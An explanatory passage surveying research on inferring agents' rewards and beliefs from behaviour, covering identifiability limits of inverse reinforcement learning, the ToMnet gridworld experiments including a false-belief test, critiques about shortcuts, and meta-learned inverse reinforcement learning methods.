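Reddy and colleagues point out that a single known task is not enough to determine an agent's beliefs, because an observer could explain anything the agent does by supposing that it believes every action leads straight to the goal. With several different goals, the same beliefs have to explain the agent's behaviour on all of them. But by the count above, each task with a known reward adds only 300 numbers, so determining 39,600 beliefs would take at least 132 tasks. In practice, the observer has to restrict what the agent might believe. Reddy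 and colleagues used at most seven adjustable numbers to describe beliefs in their tasks with continuous movement. For some experiments, they also assumed that the agent expects only results that some action could really have, though it may be wrong about which action has which result.

Reddy and colleagues tested a two-stage method on simulated agents whose wrong beliefs they had chosen. In a gridworld, the method first learned an agent's beliefs about the rules from tasks with known rewards, then accurately inferred its unknown rewards. A program that assumed the agent knew the rules failed to learn those rewards. Another program, which tried to learn rewards and beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues report that learning the right beliefs without known rewards usually proved too difficult.

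The results support the two-stage method as long as the agent's only fault is a false belief about the rules. If the agent also plans badly, the observer will mistake bad planning for odd beliefs.

### Wanting coffee or hating it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know how the agent plans. They define a planner as any function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) explains an agent with policy π if p(R) = π.

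For any reward function whatever, there is a planner that makes it fit. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores its reward function and always returns π. Applied to the woman, the possible pairs include these:

- She wants coffee and plans sensibly.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces these walks regardless.
- She wants to make exactly the turns she makes, and never looks further ahead than the next one.
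- She hates coffee, and plans carefully to get as much of what she hates as possible.

Negating both the reward and the planner in the first pair gives the last pair. In the junction example, this means y = −2 and β = −1. The log-odds of a left turn are then β(x + y) = 2 before the town rebuilds the junction and β(x − y) = −2 afterwards, the same as for a sensible woman who wants coffee. Observing more junctions would not help to tell the two pairs apart, because the two minus signs cancel in every world.

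Preferring simpler pairs does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward gives the agent's policy, and this step adds very little to the program, so no pair that explains the agent can be much simpler than the policy itself. The second and third pairs above consist of little more than a copy of the policy, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. The fourth is longer than the first by only a couple of minus signs.

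They also suspect that the sensible pair is much more complicated than the strange ones. For a real person, it would have to specify every bias and its strength, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument doesn't depend on this conjecture. Since wanting coffee and hating it are almost equally simple explanations, the observer can't use a preference for simplicity to decide which is true.

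An observer that only predicts the woman's walks can use any of the pairs, because they all predict the same walks. An observer meant to help her needs the right pair, because it would bring her coffee under the first and keep coffee away from her under the fourth. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever such a helper does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

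Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example involving beliefs. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only one possible hand of Bob's could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the odds that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he is ahead. These goals are opposites, but they lead to the same action because they are paired with different beliefs about Bob's cards. Most of us would try to find out which goal she has by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this works in practice, but only because we already assume that she isn't trying to bring about what she hates.

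### Learning how the agent plans

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data with as few assumptions as possible. Their agents were programs moving around 14-by-14 gridworlds in which seven squares carried rewards. One agent was optimal. The others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted by a nearby reward. Each agent also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. A neural network served as the planner. To score an inferred reward, the researchers had a perfect planner pursue it and measured how much of the true reward that planner collected.

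Two kinds of extra assumption worked. The program scored 89.5% on average when it was first given 7,000 policies together with their rewards, from which it could learn how the agent plans. It scored 86.4% when it was given no rewards but started from a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent. The same network scored 79.7% when the agent was simply assumed to be Boltzmann-rational and 67.0% when the agent was assumed to be optimal.

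Without the near-rational starting point, the score fell to 2.6%. It was the same for all twelve agents, so the inferred rewards probably contained no information about them and the planner alone accounted for their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows only that such solutions exist, but here a standard training procedure produced one. For the optimal agent, this version also predicted actions in new gridworlds better than the version with the starting point (72.4% correct against 63.6%), so anyone choosing between them by their predictions would have preferred it.

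Shah and colleagues conclude, rather pessimistically, that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network outweighed the gain from learning the agents' biases. The exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward from the optimal agent but only 8.7% from a noisy version of that agent. Its average over all twelve agents was 71.9%, well below that of the learned planners. In these results, the exact planner does better only when the observer has a good idea of how the agent decides.

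### Models that are slightly wrong

No observer will have exactly the right model of how people decide, so it matters how wrong the model can be. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who thinks the student plans well apart from random slips has to conclude that the student did not much mind missing the deadline. An observer who instead thinks the student gives too much weight to immediate pleasures may conclude that the student enjoys the late nights. The real explanation is that students, like everyone else, underestimate how long things take.

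Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which wrong assumptions the standard models can tolerate. The stricter of their two criteria requires the inferred reward to rank all possible policies in the same order as the true reward. The looser one requires only that both rewards have the same best policies.

Under the stricter standard, an observer that assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about β but nothing else. If the woman's true β is 2 and the observer assumes 1, it will think she cares twice as much about everything as she does, but it will still rank her preferences correctly. The same holds for maximum causal entropy. Under the looser standard, the Boltzmann observer can cope with any agent that takes every action at least occasionally and is most likely to take the best one in each state.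 That covers a wide range of imperfect agents, but not the woman who hasn't heard about the junction, since she usually goes the wrong way. An observer that assumes a perfect agent tolerates no mistakes under either standard.

Mistakes about the rules of the world or the agent's discount factor are worse. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, the maximum. At 0.5, the two have almost nothing in common. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the rules the agent plans with, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one. If it has the right rules but uses the inferred reward in a world with slightly different rules, the distance can be 1.

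The junction shows how a tiny difference can have a large effect. Suppose the woman hates the left road and loves the café, with x = −98 and y = 100. She turns left 88% of the time, as does the woman with x = 0 and y = 2. With roadworks on one day in twenty, her log-odds of a left turn become −98 + 90 = −8, so she almost never turns left, while the other woman still turns left 86% of the time.

Few people feel that strongly about a road, which is the main reason not to read the theorems as a prediction that inference will fail. The theorems describe the worst case over all possible reward functions, and an observer with a reasonable idea of how large rewards can be would rule out the worst of these functions. Skalse and Abate make a similar point about another of their theorems, which shows that small errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the reward. Their proof depends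 on agents that are almost indifferent to everything, and they suggest excluding such agents by setting a minimum size for the reward.

Some departures from rationality make the observer's job easier. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent always moves away from a hole, whichever of the two rewards beyond it is larger. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer what it wants. This helps only if the observer knows the agent is optimistic.

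### Why people can read one another

All these results also apply to human observers. The neighbour at the window has no more data than a machine would, yet immediately thinks the woman wants coffee, and other neighbours would agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could have learned them from observed behaviour alone, because the strange explanations fit that behaviour equally well.

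The neighbour presumably likes coffee too, has never met anyone who cares strongly about turning left, and assumes that people try to get what they want. These assumptions rule out nearly all the explanations in this section before the woman moves. They are less reliable when the observer and the agent have less in common. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which choices are rational in simple gambles, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. Agreement between observers is weak evidence that they are right, because observers with the same assumptions will make the same mistakes.

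A machine's designers can build in such assumptions, for example by choosing Boltzmann rationality, or the machine can learn them from agents whose goals it has been told. Shah and colleagues suggest using meta-learning to acquire a prior over planners, and mention the ToMnet as a possible way to infer beliefs.

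## The ToMnet experiments on artificial agents in gridworlds

An observer can also learn its assumptions about agents by watching many of them and checking its predictions against their later actions. Rabinowitz and colleagues built ToMnet to learn this way. Every agent it observed was a program in an 11-by-11 gridworld, so the researchers could control each agent's goals and how far it could see.

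### The training task

In each round of training, the ToMnet receives records of one agent's past episodes, each in a different, randomly generated maze, with no label identifying the agent. It then receives a query, which is a new maze with the same agent in it, sometimes together with the moves the agent has already made there. It predicts what the agent will do next, and the training procedure adjusts its weights according to how good the prediction was. The next round uses another agent. The number of past episodes varies and is sometimes zero, so the network also has to learn to make predictions about agents whose past episodes it hasn't seen.

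ToMnet's input includes the whole maze and every move the agent made, but not the agent's reward function, policy or field of view. Agents with different rewards or fields of view behave differently in the same maze, and the network can tell them apart only by their past behaviour.

This differs from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act as its teacher does, because the ToMnet never has to make the agent's moves. It may also have more information than the agent, because its input is the whole maze and the agent may have seen only a corner of it.

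### Three networks

The ToMnet consists of three neural networks. The character net turns each past episode into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together:

e_char = Σ_j f_θ(τ_j)

Here τ_j is the agent's trajectory in past episode j, f_θ is the network with weights θ, and e_char is the character embedding. The embedding contains two or eight numbers in most of the experiments. Because it is a sum, its length does not depend on how many episodes the network has received.

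The mental state net processes what the agent has done so far in the current maze:

e_mental = g_φ(τ_current up to step t−1, e_char)

The mental state net takes the character embedding as an input because the same moves can mean different things in different agents. It outputs the mental state embedding, which has 32 numbers for each of the 121 squares and so could store something like a map.

The prediction net combines both embeddings with the current state x_t and gives a probability to each possible action a:

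π̂(a | x_t, e_char, e_mental)

In most experiments, ToMnet also predicts which objects the agent will consume and how much time it will spend on each square, with later visits counting for less.

The networks are named for their intended roles, but nothing in the training forces the character net to represent desires or the mental state net to represent beliefs. All three networks train together, and the penalty for each prediction is −log π̂(a), where π̂(a) is the predicted probability of the action a that the agent took. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 2.30 if it was 10%. Except in the simplest experiment, training used two million batches of 16 examples, which gives the 32 million examples that Jara-Ettinger mentions.

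### How training on many agents produces a prior

*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) uses an example about insects to explain why this kind of training leads to something like Bayesian inference. A biologist has measured three members of a new species at 16, 12 and 15 cm and wants to predict the length of the next one. Suppose species' average lengths have a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Bayes' rule then predicts 13.8 cm, a little below the 14.3 cm average of the three measurements, because most species are smaller.

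A neural network can learn to make the same prediction without having Bayes' rule or the 10 cm figure built in. In training, it receives a few lengths from each of many species and predicts the next length. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. Aitchison proved in 1975 that, averaged over all the species one might meet, no prediction method has a lower penalty than the Bayesian one. Training that lowers the penalty therefore pushes the network towards the Bayesian answer.

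In the ToMnet, agents correspond to species and past episodes to measured insects. The weights, fixed after training, therefore act as the prior, and the character embedding acts as the posterior. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes networks with memory similarly, with a learned prior in the weights and changing activity that tracks the current task. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, take the idea more literally and learn a probability distribution over a network's weights from a collection of datasets.

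Once trained, the network makes each inference in a single pass, without the planning that IRL requires. This approach, called amortised inference, does most of the computation during training and reuses the result for every later inference.

Aitchison's theorem describes the best possible predictor, but training may not find it. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees it will, though they report that trained networks often come close, citing *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) among others. The theorem also concerns average performance over the population used in training, so it does not cover an agent from a different population.

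### Agents that move at random

Rabinowitz and colleagues could calculate the ideal prediction exactly for the agents that moved at random. Each agent could go up, down, left or right, or stay put. A parameter α determined how varied an agent's actions were. With α at 0.01, almost every agent repeated a single action nearly all the time, but that action differed from agent to agent. With α at 3, most agents mixed their actions.

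If an observer has seen an agent move N times, and n of those moves were to the left, the Bayesian probability that the next move is to the left is

(n + α) / (N + 5α)

Before the first move, the probability that the agent's next move is to the left is 20% for both populations. After one move to the left, it is 96% when α is 0.01 and 25% when α is 3. After five moves, all to the left, it is 99% and 40% respectively.

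The researchers trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents from each population. Each ToMnet's predictions were close to the exact ones for new agents from its own population, but worse for agents from other populations. According to the formula, an observer used to the near-deterministic agents would, after seeing an agent of the mixed kind step left once, assign a 96% probability to another step left, when the correct probability is 25%.

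A ToMnet trained on both populations together learned to infer which kind of agent it was observing. For an ideal observer who initially considers the two kinds equally likely, one step to the left does not help to distinguish them. A second step to the left makes the near-deterministic kind about four times as likely as the mixed kind, while any other second step makes the mixed kind about 20 times as likely as the near-deterministic kind.

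### Agents that want an object

The next agents had goals. Each maze contained up to four walls and four coloured objects, and an episode ended when the agent reached an object. The rewards for the four objects added up to 1, and nearly all of that reward was for one object, which differed from agent to agent. The penalty was 0.01 for each step and 0.05 for walking into a wall, so a ten-step detour to the favourite object reduced the agent's total reward by only 0.1 and was usually worth it. The agents saw the whole maze and planned perfectly.

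After observing an agent for one full episode, the ToMnet predicted the agent's next step, final object and likely route in a new maze. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that these predictions qualitatively matched the agents' behaviour. In a harder version, the ToMnet received only single moves, each from a different past episode. Its predictions improved as it received more of these moves. With none, it still did better than chance because all such agents share some behaviour. For example, they move out of corners, and an agent shut in with only one object goes to that object even if it prefers another, since this ends the episode and stops the penalties.

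The ToMnet was neither trained on the agents' reward functions nor required to infer them. Yet when the researchers limited the character embedding to two numbers and plotted it for 100 agents, the agents clustered by favourite object. This also happened when the network was trained only to predict the next step. Learning to predict actions was enough for the network to represent the agents' preferences, at least in a world where agents differed in little else.

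In a third version, a fifth of the agents were penalized 0.5 for each step and so generally went to the nearest object. An agent that walks to the nearest object may like it or may be avoiding a longer walk, whereas a long walk past other objects is good evidence of a preference. After one episode in which an agent went a long way to reach the orange object, the ToMnet predicted that the agent would go to the orange object from anywhere in a new maze. After one episode in which an agent took the nearest object, which was green, the ToMnet mostly predicted that the agent would go to whatever was nearby.

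### Agents with neural networks of their own

These planners were simple enough for a researcher to model by hand. Rabinowitz and colleagues then turned to agents that had learned their policies by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. The agents earned 1 point for first visiting a subgoal, marked with a star, and another for then consuming their favourite object.

There were three kinds of agent. Blind agents received only their own last action and reward, but could remember earlier ones. Sighted agents without memory saw the 5-by-5 window of squares around them and reacted to that alone. The third kind had both the window and a memory.

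The researchers trained the ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on 120 others. Each set of 120 came from only 30 separately trained neural networks, ten for each kind of agent. The researchers made four agents out of each network by permuting the objects in its input, so that a network that sought the blue object would now seek the pink one. They had trained 33 networks for each kind of agent and kept the 20 that earned the most reward.

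To find out what each part of the ToMnet contributed, the researchers trained versions without the character net, without the mental state net, and without either. They also swapped the embeddings of different agents in the full version. The table gives the results for the test agents, with the average penalty for actions converted into a typical probability.

| Version of the ToMnet | Typical probability given to the agent's actual move | Penalty for predicting consumed objects (lower is better) |
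|---|---|---|
| Neither net | 33% | 0.36 |
| Mental state net only | 38% | 0.30 |
| Character net only | 42% | 0.16 |
| Both nets | 48% | 0.14 |
| Both, with another agent's mental state embedding | 30% | 0.23 |
| Both, with another agent's character embedding | 18% | 0.78 |

Guessing at random among the five actions would be right 20% of the time. The character net accounted for most of the improvement in predicting which object an agent would consume, which makes sense because an agent's favourite object never changes. With the wrong character embedding, the predictions were worse than guessing, so the ToMnet relied on what it had inferred about each agent. The full ToMnet predicted the test agents almost as well as the agents it was trained on.

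At first, the eight numbers in the character embedding had no discernible structure. Adding a penalty for the amount of information the embedding carried made them easier to interpret. Two numbers now showed which kind of agent it was, two showed its favourite object, and the other four carried no information. The sighted agents without memory also split into two unplanned groups. One group explored mazes clockwise and the other anticlockwise, the two classic ways of following a wall.

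### The Sally-Anne test in a gridworld

An agent with a limited view and a memory can have a false belief. To produce false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues added a 0.1 probability that the four objects would randomly swap places when the agent stepped on the subgoal. If the swap happened outside the agent's window, its next move was the same as if nothing had changed. They trained the ToMnet on 40 agents with memory and a 5-by-5 window, and tested it on 40 others.

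In the gridworld version of the Sally-Anne test, the researchers laid out a path by hand so that the agent sees the blue object, which it prefers, and then has to walk away from it to reach the subgoal. In *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) compare the trip to the subgoal to Sally's leaving the room, and the swap to Anne's moving the marble. The question is whether the agent will go back to where it saw the blue object.

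If the blue object was within two squares of the agent, the agent saw it disappear and became much less likely to turn back. If it was farther away, the agent was as likely to turn back as before. The ToMnet predicted both patterns even though its own input showed where the object had gone. It therefore avoided the mistake made by the sixteen children who failed the original test.

The researchers then tried swaps in randomly generated mazes. They measured how much each swap changed the agent's action probabilities and how much it changed the ToMnet's predictions. Swaps the agents couldn't see had no effect on their next moves. The ToMnet predicted that distant swaps would matter less than close ones, but the predicted effect didn't drop sharply at the edge of the window, and swaps just beyond it were still predicted to have some effect. This is a weak form of the children's mistake, since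 the true state of the world influences the prediction when only the agent's belief should. Over longer periods, the ToMnet correctly predicted that agents would discover a swap and change course.

In another version, the agents' windows ranged from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 squares, and the ToMnet had to infer from past behaviour how far each agent could see. It predicted that agents with small windows would miss swaps that agents with large windows would notice.

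Most surprisingly, a ToMnet that had never encountered a swap in training made predictions that followed the same pattern when the researchers tested it with swaps. They concluded that an observer can develop this part of theory of mind just by watching competent agents that see only part of their world. They did not credit their architecture, which they call very straightforward.

The ToMnet had an easier task than the observer in the example of the two foods, which had to infer an agent's belief from its steps. The ToMnet could learn an agent's favourite object and field of view from past episodes, and it had a complete record of where the agent had been since. From these it could predict what the agent would believe before the agent acted on that belief. The neighbour reasons in the same way if she knows that the woman has not walked past the café since the notice went up.

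### Predicting what an agent would report

So far, the only evidence that the ToMnet modelled false beliefs came from its predictions of behaviour. To have it predict agents' beliefs directly, Rabinowitz and colleagues gave the agents an extra output, a probability for each possible location of each object. Each of the five objects, one of which was the subgoal, could be in any of 121 squares or absent, making 122 possibilities. During their own training, the agents learned to make these probabilities as accurate as they could, given what they had seen.

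The ToMnet then learned to predict the reports from the agents' visible behaviour. At test time, it correctly predicted that a swap would change an agent's report if it happened in the agent's view, but not otherwise. It also predicted that agents with smaller windows would report false beliefs more often. The character embeddings separated blind agents and those with 3-by-3 windows from the rest, but hardly distinguished 7-by-7 from 9-by-9 windows, probably because agents with the two larger windows behave similarly.

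The agents' reports came from the same memory that the policy used, but they didn't affect the agents' decisions. A trained agent would move exactly as before without this output. The memory may also contain information that affects the agent's moves but never appears in its reports, or the reverse. Predicting a report correctly is therefore good evidence about what the agent would report, but somewhat weaker evidence about what causes its moves.

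### Conditions that made the task easier

Rabinowitz and colleagues name two assumptions behind this last experiment that do not hold in the real world. One is that the observer has access to agents' reports of their beliefs. It is unclear whether people report enough of their beliefs to train such a network. The researchers suggest that an observer might instead learn from its own mental states, to which it has better access, although that access may be biased and noisy.

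The other assumption is that the observer can predict an agent's beliefs about everything in its world. In the gridworld this took 610 probabilities, but a complete list of a person's beliefs would be endless. The researchers suggest that a network might form a compact representation of an agent's beliefs that could be queried about anything, but they did not build such a network.

The ToMnet also received the whole maze as input in every experiment. A human observer often has to infer both what is behind a wall and what the agent knows about it, a problem Rabinowitz and colleagues left for later. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) ran a limited test of this with their own implementation of the ToMnet in *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*. Agents had to find a key and a door of their favourite colour, and the network predicted whether an agent was currently searching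 for something, going to it or picking it up. When the researchers hid some obstacles from the observer, accuracy on this prediction fell only from 76% to 75%, while accuracy on the agent's next action fell from 60% to 54%. This is a much weaker test than hiding the object that an agent has a false belief about.

The similarity between training and test agents probably mattered more. The test agents were new, but they had the same kinds of neural network, learned in the same way, and acted in the same kind of maze, so the weights should be a good prior for them. The similarity also let the ToMnet avoid the problem of the woman who hates coffee and plans carefully to get it. No agent in training was like that, so the network wasn't trained to infer that combination.

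Nguyen and colleagues also found that accuracy depends on the order of training. The ToMnet that reached 76% was trained on all kinds of agents mixed together. When it was trained on one kind at a time, without returning to earlier ones, its accuracy on the same agents fell to 53% or 47%, depending on the order. The researchers consider sequential training more realistic, since an observer in the world may meet only one type of agent for a while.

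### Could the network have used a shortcut?

A shortcut is a simple rule that gives the right answers on a task without the ability the task is meant to test. An image classifier, for example, may recognise an object by its usual background. In *Mind the gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) argue that shortcuts could explain many apparent successes of neural networks at theory of mind. In one experiment, an agent learned to take food only when a stronger agent could not see it. The weaker agent may have worked out what the stronger one saw, or it may have learned which combinations of position and direction were followed by a reward.

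Aru and colleagues include the ToMnet's false-belief test in their list and suggest that a network could pass it by using positions and distances. They do not claim that the ToMnet did so, but its results don't rule it out. Suppose a network has learned only that distant objects have little effect on an agent's next move. It could learn this without ever encountering a swap, since agents constantly walk past objects they cannot see. It would then predict that a nearby swap changes what the agent does and that a distant one doesn't, perhaps with a gradual transition between the two.

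A network that had learned nothing else would have trouble predicting the moves of an agent returning to an object the agent had seen earlier. In that case a distant object does affect the next move, and the network has to use either the object's present location or the location where the agent saw it. Only the location where the agent saw it gives the right prediction after an unseen swap. This is some reason to think that the ToMnet tracked what each agent had seen. The evidence is incomplete, however, because the hand-built test measured how much a swap changed the predicted probability of turning back. A network that gave turning back too low a probability with or without a swap would also have shown no change.

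The experiment with different windows rules out a fixed rule such as "ignore anything more than two squares away", but not a rule with a different distance for each agent. An agent in these mazes sees everything inside a square window and nothing outside it, so an object is visible whenever it is close enough, and only then. Further tests in such mazes therefore could not show whether the network represents visibility or distance. Walls that block the view would separate the two, because an object could then be close to an agent but invisible to it.

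A rule about distance may not disqualify the network from having a theory of mind, since people also judge what someone knows from where that person was standing. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) cites Halina, who, discussing the same dispute about animals, points out that a creature that does attribute beliefs must still infer them from observable behaviour. Relying on observable cues therefore doesn't show that it lacks a theory of mind. The paper also reports the argument that we should credit a system with attributing beliefs if it behaves accordingly across a wide range of experiments, provided we would do the same for a person. Aru and colleagues themselves note that adults fall back on shortcuts when they are busy with something else.

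By that standard, the ToMnet's successes cover too narrow a range. Nguyen and colleagues did reproduce the main result in their world of keys and doors, where the ToMnet's predictions of how much a swap would change an agent's behaviour correlated with the real changes at 0.85 to 0.93. But here too the network had trained on swaps and on the same kinds of agents and mazes it was tested on.

In *AGENT*, Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) tested an extended ToMnet on situations less like its training. The researchers showed the network animated figures choosing between objects and getting past obstacles, and tested whether it rated a sensible action as less surprising than an odd one. It ordered 90% of pairs correctly when trained on all types of trial. This fell to 65% when the researchers left the tested type out of training and 71% when they left out a whole group of related types, where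 guessing would give 50%. A program using Bayesian inverse planning scored 94% in both cases, though it had the advantage of built-in models of planning and physics.

Shu and colleagues also found that the network used a shortcut. In some trials, the object the figure liked less was behind the harder obstacle, so the network could answer correctly by predicting that the figure would avoid that obstacle. It got all of these trials right. In trials without that cue, it had to remember which object the figure preferred, and it scored 57% and 67%. These results show that a network of the same design as the original ToMnet will use such a cue when one is available, but they do not show how the original passed its Sally-Anne test, because none of the trials involved false beliefs.

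*Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) is a false-belief benchmark in which a network must choose a box with a treat in it while avoiding the box that a stronger opponent will take. The opponent may have missed a treat being hidden or moved. Networks with no special parts for modelling minds were right at least 97% of the time when they had trained on all the combinations of what the opponent knew. Those that had trained on only some combinations did well on the others only when the same choices happened to be correct. A network can therefore score highly on a false-belief task using rules that fail when the opponent's knowledge changes in an unfamiliar way.

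Aru and colleagues recommend looking inside the networks as well as testing them more widely. Probing trains a simple program to read a quantity, such as where the agent last saw the blue object, from a network's internal activity. Ablation removes the part of the network that carries that quantity. If the ToMnet still predicted the agent's return after a swap the agent hadn't seen, even with that part removed, it must have been relying on something else. The ToMnet was not designed to make such experiments easy. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), who train a network with separate belief and desire outputs, point out in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* that the ToMnet's embeddings are not guaranteed to correspond to either, so a researcher cannot simply change the belief and see what the network then predicts.

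## Later experiments on artificial agents

The ToMnet could model a new agent quickly, but it did not produce a reward function that a researcher could inspect or give to a planner. IRL does, but it usually needs many demonstrations (trajectories of an agent doing a task well) because it starts from scratch each time. From 2018 onwards, researchers used meta-learning to give IRL a better starting point. Others still used prediction, as in the ToMnet, but trained their networks on the goals and beliefs that the simulator had given each agent.

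### Learning where to start

A neural network that represents a reward function begins with some initial weights and changes them in small steps to fit the demonstrations better. When there are only a few demonstrations, many different weights fit them, so the result depends heavily on the initial ones. Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced a way to choose them in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). Their method, MAML, works with any model that learns by small steps of this kind. For one task, a step is

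φ = θ − α ∇L_train(θ)

Here θ stands for the initial weights and φ for the adapted ones. L_train measures how badly the weights fit a few examples from the task, ∇L_train is its slope, and α is the size of the step. MAML then checks how badly φ fits other examples from the same task, and chooses θ to make the total over all training tasks as small as possible:

minimise over θ: Σ_tasks L_test(θ − α ∇L_train(θ))

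The best starting point for learning can be a poor answer before any update. Suppose an observer has only one weight to learn, the value v of coffee, and there are two kinds of walker. Coffee is worth 10 points to the first kind and nothing to the second. The misfit is (v − 10)²/2 for the first kind and v²/8 for the second. The second has a smaller coefficient because those walkers' usual routes pass few cafés and so provide less evidence about v. The total misfit is smallest at v = 8. One gradient step of size 1 from there gives the correct value of 10 for the first kind, but gives 6 instead of 0 for the second. At v = 0 the total misfit is five times as large, but MAML would start there because one step gives the right answer for both kinds.

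### A few demonstrations of a new task

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied MAML to maximum-entropy IRL. Their method, MandRIL, measures misfit as the negative logarithm of the probability of the demonstrations under the inferred reward. Every step requires solving the soft Bellman equation, and MAML must also compute how the result of the step depends on the initial weights. The method therefore needs a world that is small enough to plan in and whose rules the observer knows.

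Their first world was a map of 400 squares, which the network received as an image. Each task used three figures from the game StarCraft, one as the goal and two as obstacles. The agent lost 8 points for crossing an obstacle, 2 for a grass square and 1 for a dirt square. A program that knew these penalties produced the demonstrations. After training on 1,000 such tasks, the network received demonstrations of a new one. The researchers then rearranged the figures and ran a planner with the inferred reward on the new map, a test that a reward would fail if it only reproduced the demonstrated route.

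MandRIL did well with fewer than ten demonstrations, even when the figures had not appeared in training. IRL from random initial weights needed about 20 demonstrations to match it. Xu and colleagues also tried networks that took the demonstrations as an extra input, as the ToMnet does, and learned the whole inference from examples. These networks did well on the demonstrated map but poorly on the rearranged one. A thousand tasks may have been too few for them, since the ToMnet needed millions of examples. MandRIL needs fewer examples because it has a built-in planner.

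The second world was a set of simulated houses, which the agent saw from its own position. In some tasks it had to go to an object or a room, and in others to pick up an object and take it somewhere. There were 1,004 training tasks, 236 test tasks in the same houses and 173 in new ones. The table gives the percentage of test tasks that a planner completed using the inferred reward. All rows except the first show results after five demonstrations.

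| Method | Going somewhere, familiar houses | Moving an object, familiar houses | Going somewhere, new houses | Moving an object, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MandRIL before any demonstration | 35% | 6% | 35% | 4% |
| IRL from weights that fit all training tasks on average | 84% | 37% | 90% | 38% |
| IRL from random weights | 88% | 42% | 90% | 48% |
| MandRIL | 91% | 52% | 91% | 56% |

Starting from the average was no better than starting at random, and sometimes worse. MandRIL's initial weights were nearly useless by themselves for moving objects, but they gave the best results after training on five demonstrations. The gain was large for moving objects and small for navigation, where ordinary IRL already succeeded about 90% of the time.

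The paper's title refers to a prior because a few gradient steps can't move the weights far from their starting values, θ. For a linear model with normally distributed errors, the adapted weights are exactly the most probable ones given the data and a prior centred on θ. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that for deep networks the comparison with Bayesian inference is only a coarse approximation. Like other maximum-entropy methods, MandRIL returns a single reward function, without probabilities for the alternatives.

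### A context variable

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, kept the weights fixed after training and summarised each new task in a few numbers, m, much as the ToMnet summarises an agent's character. One network infers m from a single demonstration, a second computes the reward f(s, a, m), and a third, the policy π(a | s, m), learns to behave like the demonstrators. The training demonstrations come from many tasks and are not labelled by task.

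To avoid solving a planning problem at every step, Yu and colleagues used adversarial IRL, in which a classifier tries to distinguish the demonstrators' actions from the policy's. Its estimate of the probability that an action came from a demonstrator is

D(s, a, m) = exp(f(s, a, m)) / (exp(f(s, a, m)) + π(a | s, m))

If exp(f) is 0.6 and the policy takes the action with probability 0.2, D is 0.75. Training the classifier adjusts f, because f is part of the classifier's formula. The policy learns to maximise log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π, the reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. This is the maximum-entropy objective again, but the observer can now learn by trial and error in the simulator without knowing the simulator's rules.

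The networks could still ignore m and learn one average reward for all tasks. Yu and colleagues prevented this by adding a term that favours rewards that produce behaviour from which m can be inferred. In one test, removing the term lowered the score from −14 to −39.

The experiments covered four simulated control problems: moving a point through a maze, making a four-legged "ant" walk, sweeping an object with a robot arm, and pushing an object with a robot arm. The demonstrations came from programs trained by reinforcement learning on the true rewards. In three of the problems, the method was trained on 100 tasks and tested on 30 new ones with different goal positions. The ant problem had only two tasks, walking forwards and walking backwards, so it could not test inference about new goals.

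Inferring the reward brought little advantage while the environment stayed the same, but it helped much more when the environment changed. In the maze, where a score closer to zero is better, the method scored −7.4, and a program that learned only to imitate scored −6.7. When the researchers moved the barrier to the other side after the demonstration, the imitators scored about −29 because they kept heading for the old gap. A new policy trained on the inferred reward scored −9.0, and an expert with the true reward scored −5.4. With two of the ant's legs disabled, the imitators scored below zero, while the inferred reward led to a score of 153 and the true reward to 331.

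The neighbour can work out a detour at once, whereas the new policy in the maze needed 5.4 million steps of practice and learned about the barrier by running into it. An observer using this method would expect the original agent to go straight to the new gap, even if that agent could not have known that the barrier had moved.

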